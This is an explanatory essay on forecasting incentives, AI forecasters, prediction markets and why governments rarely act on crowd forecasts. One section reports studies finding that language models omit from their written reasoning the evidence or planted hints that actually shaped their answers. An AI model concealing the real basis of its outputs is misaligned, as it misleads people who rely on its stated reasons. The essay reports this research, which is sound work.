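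Over many questions, forecasters with a bad theory should make worse forecasts and fall behind. This works for elections and central bank meetings, where results come quickly. On AI risk there are fewer results to learn from, and the theory matters more because a government has to know what is causing a danger before it can reduce it. Only the written rationales show that the two camps exist.

### Reasons written after the number

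Forecasters may also choose a number by instinct and then look for an argument to support it. In the Good Judgment Project's last season, they could tick a box if they had used a comparison class. Their ticks correlated at only 0.29 with what the program of Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues found in their written rationales. The ticks also predicted accuracy less well than the rationales did (0.15 against 0.33). This suggests that people don't report their own reasoning accurately, though the program made mistakes too, since its scores correlated at just 0.52 with human judgments of the same feature.

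A reader can check a base rate whether the forecaster thought of it before or after choosing her number. But the order matters to someone who wants to change her mind. If she chose 5% by instinct and added the argument later, refuting the argument won't change her forecast. This may be one reason why months of debate in the 2022 tournament barely brought the two sides closer.

### Shared arguments and shared mistakes

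Forecasters persuaded by the same argument can all make the same error. Kotamraju and Blanco read 400 explanations from days when their network had given the wrong answer. Of the explanations attached to wrong forecasts, 31.5% referred to earlier forecasts, compared with 16% of those attached to correct ones. This is only indirect evidence of copying, because the count includes people who referred to their own earlier forecasts.

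Sharing arguments helps individual forecasters, as the gains from teamwork show, but it can make the crowd's average forecast less accurate. In the earlier example of 100 people with a shared error of about 10 percentage points and personal errors of about 20, one person is typically off by 22 points and the average by about 10. If they all read the same convincing argument, and it cuts their personal errors to 5 but raises the shared error to 14, one person's typical error falls from 22 points to about 15, while the average's error rises from about 10 to 14.

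Bad arguments spreading among teammates don't seem to have hurt Good Judgment's teams much, since their weighted forecasts beat a market whose traders had no teammates. But the teams were small and separate, so a bad argument could mislead one team without reaching the others. If every AI forecaster reads the same article, a bad argument in it could mislead all of them.

The persuasiveness measure would not detect the problem, because it averages over individual readers. In the example, it would reward the argument with about 0.028 even though the argument made the crowd's forecast worse. Organisers could guard against this by also scoring the crowd's combined forecast before and after people read the argument.

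## Ways to get accurate forecasts and published reasons together

Asking forecasters for written reasons barely reduces their accuracy, but someone with valuable evidence may still leave it out. Organisers can respond by changing what they pay for, or by delaying publication until the forecaster has gained something from the evidence, though no design completely removes the incentive to withhold it.

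### Shared team scores

Teammates have little reason to hide evidence from one another if they all earn the same score. In *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, Sempere suggests choosing people with good records and rewarding them according to the accuracy of the group's forecast. Teammates see each other's reasons immediately, but the organisers must publish the team's discussion for anyone else to see them.

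When a team shares a score, each member gets only part of the benefit of their own work. Suppose the engineer whose maintenance records justify a 60% forecast is on a team of ten, and everyone else says 30%. The team earns $100 for each one-point gain in its log score and splits the money equally. If she shares the records and the team moves to 60%, it earns an extra $19.20 on average, and her share is $1.92. She may not bother if writing up the records takes more than a few minutes. The organisers could pay every member the full $19.20, but that would cost ten times as much. Smaller teams also reduce free-riding, though they have less information to pool.

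Teams may also hide evidence from each other. If only the best team wins a prize, a team that publishes its reasons helps its rivals, so teams will probably keep their reasons private until the questions close.

An organiser can avoid this by treating all contestants as one team. For its Fall 2026 cup, Metaculus (2026) offers $5,000 in prizes and adds $2,500 if the crowd forecast beats a guest forecaster, Kiko Llaneras. The bonus gives contestants only a weak common interest. A contestant who expects 5% of the prize money would get $125 of the bonus. If her comments raise the crowd's chance of winning by two percentage points, they are worth $2.50 to her. If they also reduce her share of the main pool from 5% to 4.9%, they cost her $5.

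### Private forecasts, published later

Organisers can collect forecasts and reasons privately, close the question to further forecasts, and then publish everything. Forecasters earn money for their own accuracy, and nobody can use the engineer's records to catch up with her. This requires a score that counts only the forecast in place at a set time. Metaculus uses such a score in its contests between AI bots and professional forecasters, and hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying.

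Evidence published after the forecast comes too late to improve it. If only one forecaster in 25, an engineer, has seen the records, the group's median will stay near 30%. To fix this, the organisers can have everyone forecast again after reading the published reasons, and pay a shared bonus for the accuracy of the new median. The engineer then has a reason to do research before the first round and no reason to hide the findings afterwards.

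Some forecasters would still hold back some of their reasoning. Someone with a good model of data center delays might describe it vaguely to keep an advantage in the next contest. Waiting until a question closes to publish the records can also be dangerous, because they might reveal a fault in a power grid that its operator needs to know about immediately.

Traders on Manifold discussed a market version of this idea under the question *Will Manifold implement robust and successful incentives for publicizing information?* An "informant" would privately send evidence to a wealthy trader, or "whale", and take a share of the profits on the whale's next bets. The site would automatically publish the evidence after a delay. The question's author saw that informants could invent evidence and hope the price happened to move the right way, so they might have to share losses too. It would also be hard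 to tell which profits came from the informant's evidence and which from later news.

The question resolved No at the end of 2024 because Manifold had not introduced such a system. It had also removed readers' ability to tip good comments. One trader thought comments had become slightly worse since then, but doubted that the removal of tips was the cause.

Another trader gave an example of the secrecy these schemes have to overcome. Several people had worked out the prime factors of a large number that was the subject of a Manifold market, and they kept quiet for days even though the market used only play money. He could have bought every available contract at once, but he made more by trading slowly while others bet against him. A second trader had tried the same tactic and lost most of his profit when someone else placed a large bet first.

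### Hiding the crowd forecast

Hiding the crowd forecast at first, as Metaculus does on many questions, makes people work out their own forecasts. Suppose an event has a 30% chance and informed contestants all forecast 30%. An uninformed contestant who can see that forecast can copy it and get a peer score of about zero, the same as everyone else. If the forecast is hidden and they guess 50%, they will lose 8.2 points on average.

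Hiding the market price from forecasters may also improve the reasons they give. In one test of forecasting skill, superforecasters could see a market price for each question. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, quotes one who wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right," which gives readers no information about the event.

However, hiding the crowd forecast doesn't reward forecasters for explaining their own. It also keeps the crowd forecast from the public when a question is new, and forecasters can often find a similar question on another site to copy from. Once the crowd forecast appears, they can again gain by copying it, unless the organisers score the forecasts made before then.

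### Prizes for useful comments

A prize for the most useful comment pays people directly for sharing their reasons, and readers see those reasons while the question is still open. But choosing the winner is difficult. Sempere notes that if forecasters vote for one another's comments and votes are worth money, each would rather receive votes than give them. He suggests having one group gather information and earn money from votes, and another make forecasts, earn money for accuracy and cast the votes. The second group would then lose nothing by voting for a helpful comment.

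Voters may still reward comments that read well over comments that are right. Sempere raises this concern about a Metaculus tournament that gave prizes for reasoning, and evidence that readers overrate long rationales supports him. If organisers pay for comments that move the price, someone could post a comment just before election results come out and collect money for a movement the results caused. On questions that resolve, organisers can instead use the persuasiveness score, which rewards comments for making readers more accurate.

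Organizers can also require forecasters to disclose their methods to receive an accuracy prize. Metaculus requires the winners of its bot tournaments, which had a $50,000 prize pool in spring 2026, to complete a survey about how their systems work. It received 58 responses, including voluntary ones from entrants who didn't win, and publishes the advice in them for other bot makers. But this requirement can't make anyone reveal everything. The winner, GreeneiBot2, published an overview of its method but kept its code private.

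### A subsidised market with separate explanations

A sponsor can subsidise a market to get a price and pay for explanations separately. With Hanson's automated market maker and the liquidity parameter b set at $10,000, the sponsor risks losing at most $6,931. The engineer would lose about $1,869 in expected profit if she published her records before trading, so the sponsor would have to offer her at least that much to publish first. If she publishes after trading, the sponsor need only pay for her time.

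Buying a trader's explanation after she has traded is much cheaper, but by then she owns contracts and can profit by exaggerating. The sponsor could require her to disclose her holdings and keep them until the question resolves, so that she would gain nothing from a temporary rise in the price. But few people would accept that condition on a contract that runs for five years.

The sponsor could instead hire an analyst who doesn't trade and so has no position to defend. But if the engineer raised the price without saying why, the analyst would have to guess at her reasons.

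### Paid panels with a small accuracy bonus

Panels such as LEAP pay mainly for participation, so members lose little by explaining their forecasts, and nothing if the bonus depends only on their own scores. But a small bonus doesn't pay for much research. Suppose each question carries a bonus of $100 × (1 − Brier score). If an hour's reading would improve a panellist's expected score from 0.20 to 0.15, it would add $5 to her expected bonus. An organiser who wants more research has to offer a larger bonus, or pay for the hours directly and trust panellists to use them well.

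### How to divide $50,000

Suppose an organiser has $50,000 for 20 questions about AI risk that will all resolve within a year, and recruits 25 forecasters. They first forecast privately, and the organiser keeps the median as a fixed benchmark. Forecasters earn one point for every 0.01 by which their later Brier score beats the benchmark's. Each earns an average of three points per question, so the group earns 1,500 in total. The organiser divides the accuracy money in proportion to points and the explanation money equally among the 500 rationales, provided each contains evidence that a reader can check.

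One strong forecaster expects to earn 100 points. Another hour of research would earn her five more. If she published her best evidence while a question was open, each of the other 24 forecasters would gain two points.

| Accuracy / explanations | Her gain from an hour's research | Payment per rationale | Her loss from publishing early |
|---|---|---|---|
| $45,000 / $5,000 | $140 | $10 | $93 |
| $25,000 / $25,000 | $78 | $50 | $52 |
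| $5,000 / $45,000 | $16 | $90 | $10 |

Suppose she values her time at $60 an hour. The first division encourages her to do plenty of research, write a few lines and leave out her best evidence. Under the equal division, research is still worth her time, and the payment for a rationale almost covers what she loses by sharing that evidence. The last division encourages long explanations based on what she already knew, because an hour's research earns only $16.

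Publishing costs her money because the prize fund is fixed and points for others reduce her share. The organiser could instead pay $30 for every point, the average rate under the first division. Publishing would then cost her nothing, but the organiser would owe the other forecasters an extra $1,440 for that one question.

Publishing the rationales only after the forecasts close removes the losses in the last column and lets the organiser spend more on accuracy. With $35,000 for accuracy and $15,000 for explanations, an hour's research earns the forecaster about $109 and each rationale earns $30, enough for half an hour's writing. Delaying is probably better when the reasons can wait. If they might contain an urgent warning, the equal division is safer. For questions about 2100, the accuracy money would have to go to reciprocal scoring or explanations.

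### What AI forecasters can supply

An AI forecaster is usually a general language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that takes it through a long research process. Publishing the model's reasons doesn't put a prize at risk. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked a system from FutureSearch whether Americans would catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040. In five minutes, and for $8, it gave a 7% chance and cited 212 sources. Its reasons included the more than 200 viruses that cause colds, the failure of 50 years of vaccine research, and the lack of routine national counts that could confirm a fall. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%.

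At that price, 500 forecasts with reasons would cost $4,000. The systems' close agreement is weak evidence that their forecasts are right, since they may have read the same sources. Nobody will know the answer until 2040.

Organisers can publish forecasts and reasons together, as Bright Line Watch did in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). Readers can search forecasts and reasons from the companies FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic, and compare them with forecasts from experts and the Metaculus crowd.

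### The ForecastBench dispute

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests AI systems on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Half come from data series such as share prices, and half from the forecasting sites Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on the questions from forecasting sites.

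The benchmark converts Brier scores into an index:

index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

A perfect forecaster scores 100, and someone who always says 50% scores 50. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that in the autumn superforecasters scored 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and language models without special tuning just over 61. The gap between superforecasters and the best AI systems is equivalent to about 0.0006 Brier points.

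A system described as "indistinguishable" from human forecasters may still be less accurate than they are. For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41, so a system as accurate as the humans would fall at least that far behind them by chance about 41% of the time. The p-values for the xAI and DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16, which makes a real human advantage more plausible in those cases.

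Good Judgment Inc. objected a week later in *Not So Fast*, which points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024, while the AI systems keep improving and answer newer questions. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and update their forecasts together. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, though its co-founder Philip Tetlock is also the institute's president.

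The age of the human forecasts matters mainly because the two sides answered different questions. The institute adjusts for difficulty, but acknowledges that its adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Dominus checked whether the mix of questions from forecasting sites had helped or hurt the superforecasters, and found that correcting for it changed their score by only 0.0006 Brier points. This resolves part of the objection, but the margin of error is wide because only 57 of those human forecasts have resolved.

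No statistical adjustment can show how the superforecasters would have done in teams. ForecastBench uses the median of 39 people's forecasts, which removes many individual errors, but these people did not have the discussion that helped Good Judgment's teams. The fairest reading is that AI has caught up with superforecasters working alone but hasn't been tested on ForecastBench against superforecasters working in teams. The institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026.

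### Few systems beat the market price

On the questions from forecasting sites, both people and AI systems could see a recent market price. Good Judgment notes that forecasts by an earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with those prices. A system could therefore score well mostly by repeating what human traders thought.

Dominus used 423,396 forecasts to compare 527 entries with the market. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, beating the market by 0.022 and 0.017 Brier points, and each result would be significant if it were the only one tested.

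Dominus describes the market forecast as the price that entrants saw, but the test uses the price from ten days later, when forecasts were due. The later price was more accurate by about 0.008 Brier points, which makes the test slightly harsher than it sounds. Even against the older price, 75% of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard did no better than a forecaster who copied it.

The institute's baseline models did much better when given the market price. Their median index was 51.5 without it, barely better than always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9. These are simple models without research tools, so the best systems probably depend on the price less. *AIA Forecaster (2025)* reports a better Brier score for its system (0.075) than for the market price (0.096) on such questions, but the test used past questions, where a system may come across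 the answer while searching.

Many questions about AI risk have no active market. If a forecasting system could see market prices when it was tested, its scores may overstate how well it would forecast these questions.

Written reasons can reveal this dependence. According to Good Judgment, the Financial Times tested an AI system on US interest rate decisions and found that it did no better and no worse than the market. In its rationale for the April 2026 meeting, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers", so someone who already knew the market price would have learned little from its forecast.

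### Bots against professionals in 2026

In the Metaculus Cup, people and bots compete on about fifty questions each season. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and Preseen's bot came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20, with the summer cup still running, a bot called laertes was first and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, calls such contests closer to exhibitions than strict tests. Luck plays a large part. Preseen's bot, which came third in spring, was 40th in the summer cup when Alexander checked.

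Metaculus' contests between its professionals and the ten best bots are a better test, because the bots can't see the human forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the bots' average score against the professionals, which is negative when the professionals do better. It rose from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 to −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer. The summer difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). Four individual professionals still finished ahead of every bot.

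Choosing good forecasters matters for bots as well as for people. The median forecast of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the median forecast of the best ten.

Bots and top human forecasters are now about equally accurate on questions that resolve within months. Both have more trouble forecasting AI. For example, the same kinds of bots badly underestimated AI's recent progress in mathematics.

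### Are an AI's stated reasons the real ones?

A language model can produce a convincing argument for almost any number, so researchers have tested whether the arguments match what drives the forecasts. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) removed one news article at a time from the material given to a small model trained for forecasting. For 23% of the articles whose removal changed the forecast most, the model's written reasoning stayed the same, so a reader could not have told from it that the article mattered.

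The model's reasoning disclosed the influence of false evidence more often. When the researchers inserted made-up articles, it left out their influence only 2.9% of the time. They also had a larger model from the same family answer before reasoning, and that answer usually matched its final one. The reasoning improved accuracy a little but mostly supported a choice the model had already made, which may also be true of human forecasters.

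Readers often see a model's final answer but not the longer reasoning before it. *Lie to Me (2026)* tested whether models disclose using hints planted in questions. In the most extreme case, GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hints in 93% of its private reasoning and in none of its final answers. The test didn't involve forecasting, but it suggests that a short published rationale can leave out an influence that appears in the model's private reasoning.

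A neat argument isn't a reliable sign of honesty either. *Simulated Ignorance Fails (2026)* asked models to forecast past events while ignoring what they already knew about the outcomes. Models trained to reason at length were the worst at ignoring that knowledge, even though their written reasoning looked the cleanest.

An organiser can check an AI's reasons by running the forecast again without a piece of evidence, which is impossible with a person. Suppose a system gives a 12% chance of an AI-caused power failure and cites a failed safety test. If the forecast stays at 12% without the test report, the report wasn't the reason. If it drops to 5%, readers know roughly how much the report mattered. At $8 a run, testing ten sources would cost $80, and organisers could publish the results beside the rationale.

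### Conditional forecasts

Policymakers often want to know how a risk would change if they acted, which calls for a conditional forecast. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found around November 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones. Researchers he spoke to thought the systems had since improved but were still worse than top superforecasters. They wouldn't guess how the systems compared with an average smart person.

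A model's probabilities may contradict each other. In the earlier example about an AI system copying itself onto outside computers, the chance of the copying and the risks with and without it implied a 3.6% risk of extinction. If a model uses those figures but gives 6% for the overall risk, it has made a mistake. Organisers can find such mistakes immediately, even in forecasts about 2100.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured this kind of inconsistency in 15 models, using questions about share prices. They calculated the profit someone could guarantee by betting against each model's probabilities. In one example, a model gave 40% and 38.3% to two outcomes that can't both happen, but 81.7% to one or the other happening. The guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar staked against the most consistent model to 20 cents against the least. Inconsistency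 increased when questions linked several days or companies, and irrelevant details in the prompt could make it ten times worse.

Conditional forecasts about AI risk link many events, so organisers should expect similar trouble. The more consistent models in the study also tended to be more accurate, though a model can pass the consistency check and still be wrong.

AI systems can also try to separate cause from coincidence by making forecasts for many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations. No human panel would forecast them all, but at $8 each an AI could do it for about $8,200. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, but he knows of no studies of how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision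 and play it out many times.

### Operators who trade on the forecasts

An AI forecaster has no reason of its own to hide evidence, but the company that runs it may have one. One founder told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. FutureSearch, which sells forecasts to the public, told him it was beating the stock market by 25%.

A company like this can make more from some forecasts by trading on them than by selling them. Even in a small market, the error the engineer spotted was worth about $19 to her. If the system could find such errors reliably, an operator who sells forecasts for $8 would make more by trading first. The customer might then get the forecast after the price had moved, or not at all.

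The motive to withhold reasons for trading profit should be strongest on questions with large markets and early deadlines, such as interest rates or which company will have the top model. It should be much weaker for AI catastrophes decades away, where markets are small or don't exist. Trading profits may therefore do less to prevent disclosure on these distant risks, where written reasons matter most.

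Competition gives companies a separate reason to keep their methods secret. An organiser who doesn't want to depend on these companies can run an open-source forecaster and record every source and draft. The best open-source bot in Metaculus' spring 2026 tournament, nostreambot, came 11th out of 173.

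## What policymakers can do with prices, tournament forecasts and panel reports

An official can have an accurate forecast and good reasons for it, yet use neither. When forecasters say they have informed policy, they may mean that somebody cited a forecast, that an official read it, or that it changed an official's decision.

A forecast should change an official's decision only if it moves her estimate past the point where acting becomes worthwhile. Suppose that delaying an AI release would cost $30 million and would prevent an accident that would otherwise cost $100 million. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of the accident is more than 30%. An official who thinks the chance is 20% should switch to delaying the release if she trusts a forecast of 40%. If she already thinks it is 40%, she should delay the release with or without a better forecast of 60%.

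The evidence that people cite forecasts is good, because anyone can count citations. The evidence that officials read them is weaker and comes mostly from interviews and from forecasting programs' own accounts. The evidence that forecasts change decisions is weakest, since nearly all of it comes from people who produce forecasts, and they keep most of the details confidential.

### How much of Kalshi and Polymarket is useful?

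In a 2026 study for Asterisk, Dan Schwarz tried to find out how much of the trading on the two exchanges produces information that somebody could act on. He set up Google's current internal prediction market in 2020, later worked at Metaculus, and now runs the AI forecasting company FutureSearch.

He examined about 194,000 markets, including every one on Kalshi and Polymarket from January 2024 to March 8, 2026, and a sample of older ones on Kalshi. He first removed whole categories he considered useless, such as sports, cryptocurrency, celebrities, weather and company earnings, which left 13,500. He then used FutureSearch's software to sort these by five possible benefits, adjusting the criteria until he was satisfied. Only 6,797 markets, or 3.5% of the original set, passed both steps.

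| Possible benefit | Markets | Volume | Schwarz's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring risks such as wars and bank failures | 2,821 | $3.8 billion | Useful, mostly through news coverage |
| Planning for policy changes | 1,710 | $1.42 billion | Accurate but little used; markets on tariffs are the best |
| Interpreting news | 1,647 | $1.25 billion | Mostly repeats other forecasts, only faster |
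| Checking leaders' claims | 184 | $173 million | Unlikely to change decisions |
| Producing new information, including about AI | 435 | $25 million on AI | Likely demand, but poor questions |

The 435 figure is the total minus the other categories. The selection depends heavily on Schwarz's judgment. He concedes that earnings forecasts could be useful in theory, and another analyst might have kept the weather category.

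Schwarz found both plenty of trading and clear demand only in risk monitoring. This category includes 199 conflict markets that resolve daily or weekly, so readers can follow an escalation almost as it happens. Reuters, Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal have all cited prices from such markets. Schwarz names energy traders and shipping companies as the most concrete beneficiaries during the 2026 Iran war, though he gives no example of a company that rerouted a ship. The clearest decision in his article is his own choice to cancel a trip in February 2020 after reading about COVID-19 on Metaculus.

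He also found that these markets monitor risks but don't detect them, because a story has to be big before it attracts enough traders. When Kalshi opened in 2021, it offered weekly questions on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, much as experts had recommended. The questions attracted only $8,000 each on average, and the forecasts were badly wrong several times. Traders gave Germany a 3% chance of reaching a case count that it then exceeded when the Omicron variant arrived. No hospital system or disease agency seems to have adopted the prices.

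Three questions account for almost half the money in the policy markets: whether the US government would shut down, whether Judy Shelton would be nominated to chair the Federal Reserve, and whether TikTok would be banned. Schwarz thought the 196 markets on tariffs were more valuable because many businesses could use them to plan.

### When more trading meant more accuracy

Schwarz compared similar markets on the same exchange at 7, 30 and 90 days before they settled. Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample, those with higher volume were more accurate. This was true on both exchanges, and for both the markets he considered useful and those he considered useless. He found no statistically significant relationship between volume and accuracy among shorter markets.

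He suggests two explanations. Short markets with heavy trading may be on entertaining subjects that attract uninformed people, and experts may need time to join. Or a large volume may come from a few people betting thousands of dollars each, so the price reflects only a few people's judgment. An official should therefore not treat a million dollars of trading on a one-month contract as a sign that the price is right.

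The growth of the exchanges hasn't helped policymakers much lately. Trading in the useful markets peaked at $534 million a month around the 2024 election and was about $466 million when Schwarz wrote, while the median market's volume fell from $81,000 to $42,000. Accuracy stopped improving in early 2025. Too few questions overlapped for Schwarz to compare the exchanges with Metaculus or Manifold, and he notes that the exchanges haven't been shown to be more accurate than older methods.

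The AI markets, mostly on which company would have the top model, had attracted less than 1% of what people had bet on risk monitoring. Schwarz could not imagine a policymaker learning much from them about what to regulate, or a firm learning which supplier to choose. Kalshi's weekly contracts on the best AI are too short for planning and settle according to Arena, a website where users vote for the answers they prefer. A model can win votes by writing pleasant answers, which has little to do with whether it could help someone attack a power grid.

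Schwarz expects people to ask chatbots about the future instead of looking up prices, partly because a chatbot can explain itself and answer follow-up questions. His company would benefit if he is right. He also writes that Metaculus, his former employer, has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years "with minimal institutional impact", so the lack of money on a site can't be the only obstacle.

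### Questions that score well and questions leaders ask

Michael Story, who worked on the Good Judgment Project, advises most organisations against running their own market or tournament. In *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, he argues that such contests need players, and players want simple questions with rules nobody can dispute. His example is whether North Korea will test an intercontinental missile that flies more than 900 miles before a set date. But a leader wants to know how worried to be about North Korea, or what to do about it.

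AI questions have the same problem. An official deciding how much to spend on protecting hospitals would have learned very little from the Metaculus question about a $1 billion AI cyberattack, because an attack costing $900 million would have produced the same answer as no attack.

Story's second objection is that forecasters who only answer questions can't warn anyone about a danger the organisers haven't thought of, because somebody has to notice a problem before writing a question about it. He also points out that tournaments produce better information about the forecasters than about the world, and that they cost at least six figures, including software, prizes, a manager and the many hours it takes to write good questions. Most employees don't enjoy forecasting. An employer of 100,000 people needs only the keenest hundred, but a small organisation may not have enough keen forecasters.

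He thinks penalties for being wrong help where people have reasons to lie or are too emotional to judge well, as in an epidemic. He also thinks tournaments are useful for identifying talented forecasters whom an organisation can later consult. During the pandemic, Story found that superforecasters' most useful ideas mostly appeared in private briefings, group chats and Twitter posts rather than in their official forecasts.

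Story's alternative, at a company called the Swift Centre, starts from one large topic, such as whether Russia will use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine and what would follow. A panel of forecasters with good records chooses smaller questions, many of them conditional, and gives probabilities with written comments. Story acknowledges that he is promoting his own business. He explains why such a briefing should be more useful than a list of probabilities, but gives no example of a briefing changing a leader's decision.

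### Why US intelligence agencies did not adopt crowd forecasts

The US intelligence agencies had better access to crowd forecasts than almost anyone. Their internal prediction market ran on a classified network from 2010 to 2020 and collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) quotes one insider's estimate that finished intelligence reports cited the market only 10 to 20 times in total. None of the people interviewed for the paper knew of any attempt to include results from prediction polls, such as Good Judgment's, in a finished report.

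Part of the trouble was that no agency took lasting responsibility for the market. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates assessments across the intelligence agencies, took it over and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was outside their job of researching new ones. Funding ended in 2020.

Between June 2021 and May 2022, Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew these projects, from regional analysts to a national security adviser. Fifteen blamed bureaucratic problems, such as no office being responsible or analysts gaining nothing by citing the market. Fourteen mentioned a lack of interest among decision-makers, and twelve said that people didn't know how accurate the forecasts were. Only two mentioned a lack of transparency, and two mentioned difficulty of use. One analyst had assumed that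 the forecasters were bored colleagues with no real work to do.

These counts probably understate how much officials care about reasons, because the researchers based them mainly on answers to a question about how new programs could outlast the research stage. That question leads to talk of budgets and sponsors. When they asked what should accompany a crowd forecast in a report, most interviewees wanted an explanation of the method. Others wanted to know who had taken part, how accurate they had been, and what evidence they had used. One said that readers struggled to interpret a probability without the logic behind it, which neither the market nor the polls had summarised.

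Another interviewee argued that most important foreign policy choices don't depend on whether a risk is 20% or 40%. That is sometimes true, as when a precaution is worth taking at either figure. In the example of the delayed AI release, though, the difference would change the decision. Samotin and colleagues also cite experiments in which small differences in probability influenced national security professionals' choices, although the participants faced none of the usual political consequences.

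Interviewees most often suggested a senior sponsor as the remedy. Several thought analysts would soon start using crowd forecasts if a high-ranking official asked for them, or if some appeared in the President's Daily Brief. Sixty percent favored requiring analysts to mention relevant crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement. Opponents feared that analysts would treat this as a formality.

Story suspects forecasters of flattering themselves when they blame bureaucracy and ignorance, because he has often advised leaders against a tournament even when they were enthusiastic about forecasting. The interviews partly support him, since one official thought the tools made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". The researchers found most interviewees through their contacts in forecasting, so the interviewees may have viewed the method more favorably than a typical analyst would.

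### The RAND Forecasting Initiative and Cosmic Bazaar

RAND, a policy research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, took over the forecasting site that began as CSET-Foretell. RAND (2025) said it aimed to make the site the world's leading crowd forecasting program on policy questions. The program has since closed, though it was still resolving questions in the spring of 2026. It resolved *How much net income will ASML report in Q1 2026?* on April 16.

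The archive of the RAND Forecasting Initiative lists totals of 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts and 183,752 written rationales, or about nine rationales for every ten forecasts. It preserves the accuracy rankings and the history of the crowd's estimate on 298 scored questions, but the comments are no longer available. A future official can therefore check what the crowd predicted and whether it was right, but can't learn much about the forecasters' reasoning.

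The RAND Forecasting Initiative reports in *RAND’s 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024) that it supplied forecasts that year to RAND researchers studying Russian disinformation before Germany's 2025 election, and to a government sponsor interested in several possible crises. It also posed questions about China's ability to make advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on the chips that AI needs. Ying Yi Dang, the RAND fellow who worked on those questions, expected the results to "help inform proposed policy actions". The overview is reasonable evidence that researchers read the forecasts, but it doesn't identify any decision that changed because of them.

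RAND later compared the crowd with an expert Delphi panel on the lithography questions. According to ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China’s Lithography Leap* (2026), the two groups identified similar influences and the experts were slightly more accurate. The forecasts were for 2026 and 2030, so very little could be scored when the study appeared in May 2026. For an official deciding on export controls, the fact that two separate groups named the same obstacles may be more useful than the accuracy comparison.

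Britain's program, Cosmic Bazaar, belongs to the office that sets standards for intelligence analysis across the government. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* describes how participants forecast anonymously, vote for helpful comments and attend seminars on the topics they forecast. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) reports that the program collected more than 10,000 forecasts in its first year from 1,300 people in 41 departments and several allied countries. Only about 200 of them took part regularly each month, which fits Story's view that few employees enjoy forecasting.

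By February 2023 Cosmic Bazaar had 2,000 forecasters. INFER (2023), as RAND's program was then called, announced that the two sites would post identical questions about AI and other technologies and compare the answers. INFER promised early warnings and better policy decisions, but no decision by either government is publicly known to have followed from the comparison.

People who still want governments to use crowd forecasts now tend to present them as an addition to ordinary analysis. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) proposes combining them with methods that analysts already use, such as scenario planning and having a team argue the opponent's side. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* recommended a new government pilot and suggested RAND's program as one possible developer.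 fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking* warns that simply making forecasts available means hoping that policymakers will look for them.

### A workshop on AI policy

In 2023 Metaculus worked with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit known for its open letter calling for a pause in AI development, on a project meant to help US policymakers. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports the results of a two-day meeting between professional forecasters and experts.

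The organisers began with four scenarios for 2030, which differed in how quickly AI advanced and whether companies and countries cooperated. Experts listed developments that would push the world towards each scenario. The organisers picked the twenty or so most important, matched them with possible policies and wrote forecasting questions about them. This addresses part of Story's complaint, because the questions came from a larger concern rather than from whatever was easiest to score.

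The participants were most optimistic about export controls on AI models and about restricting what outside software can have a model do, so that nobody could use the model to set off rapid self-improvement. They thought the US government was unlikely to take meaningful action soon.

About 20 people took part, but only five or six answered the average question, and Metaculus warned that the forecasts had "low to moderate resilience". The median probability that more than ten organisations would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 was 51% or 68%, depending on policies for computer hardware. Suppose five people had answered 20%, 40%, 51%, 68% and 80%. If the person who said 40% had said 75% instead, the median would have risen from 51% to 68%, so one person's change of mind could produce the whole apparent effect of a policy.

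The project produced scenarios, forecasts and a tentative ranking of policies, but no decision is known to have followed. In June 2026, three years after participants had favored export controls, the US government used them on two Anthropic models, but no public evidence shows that the workshop played any part. Small groups are common in this kind of work. *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, by Anderson-Samways and Delaney, drew on six professional forecasters and five policy experts, who first received data on comparable past innovations.

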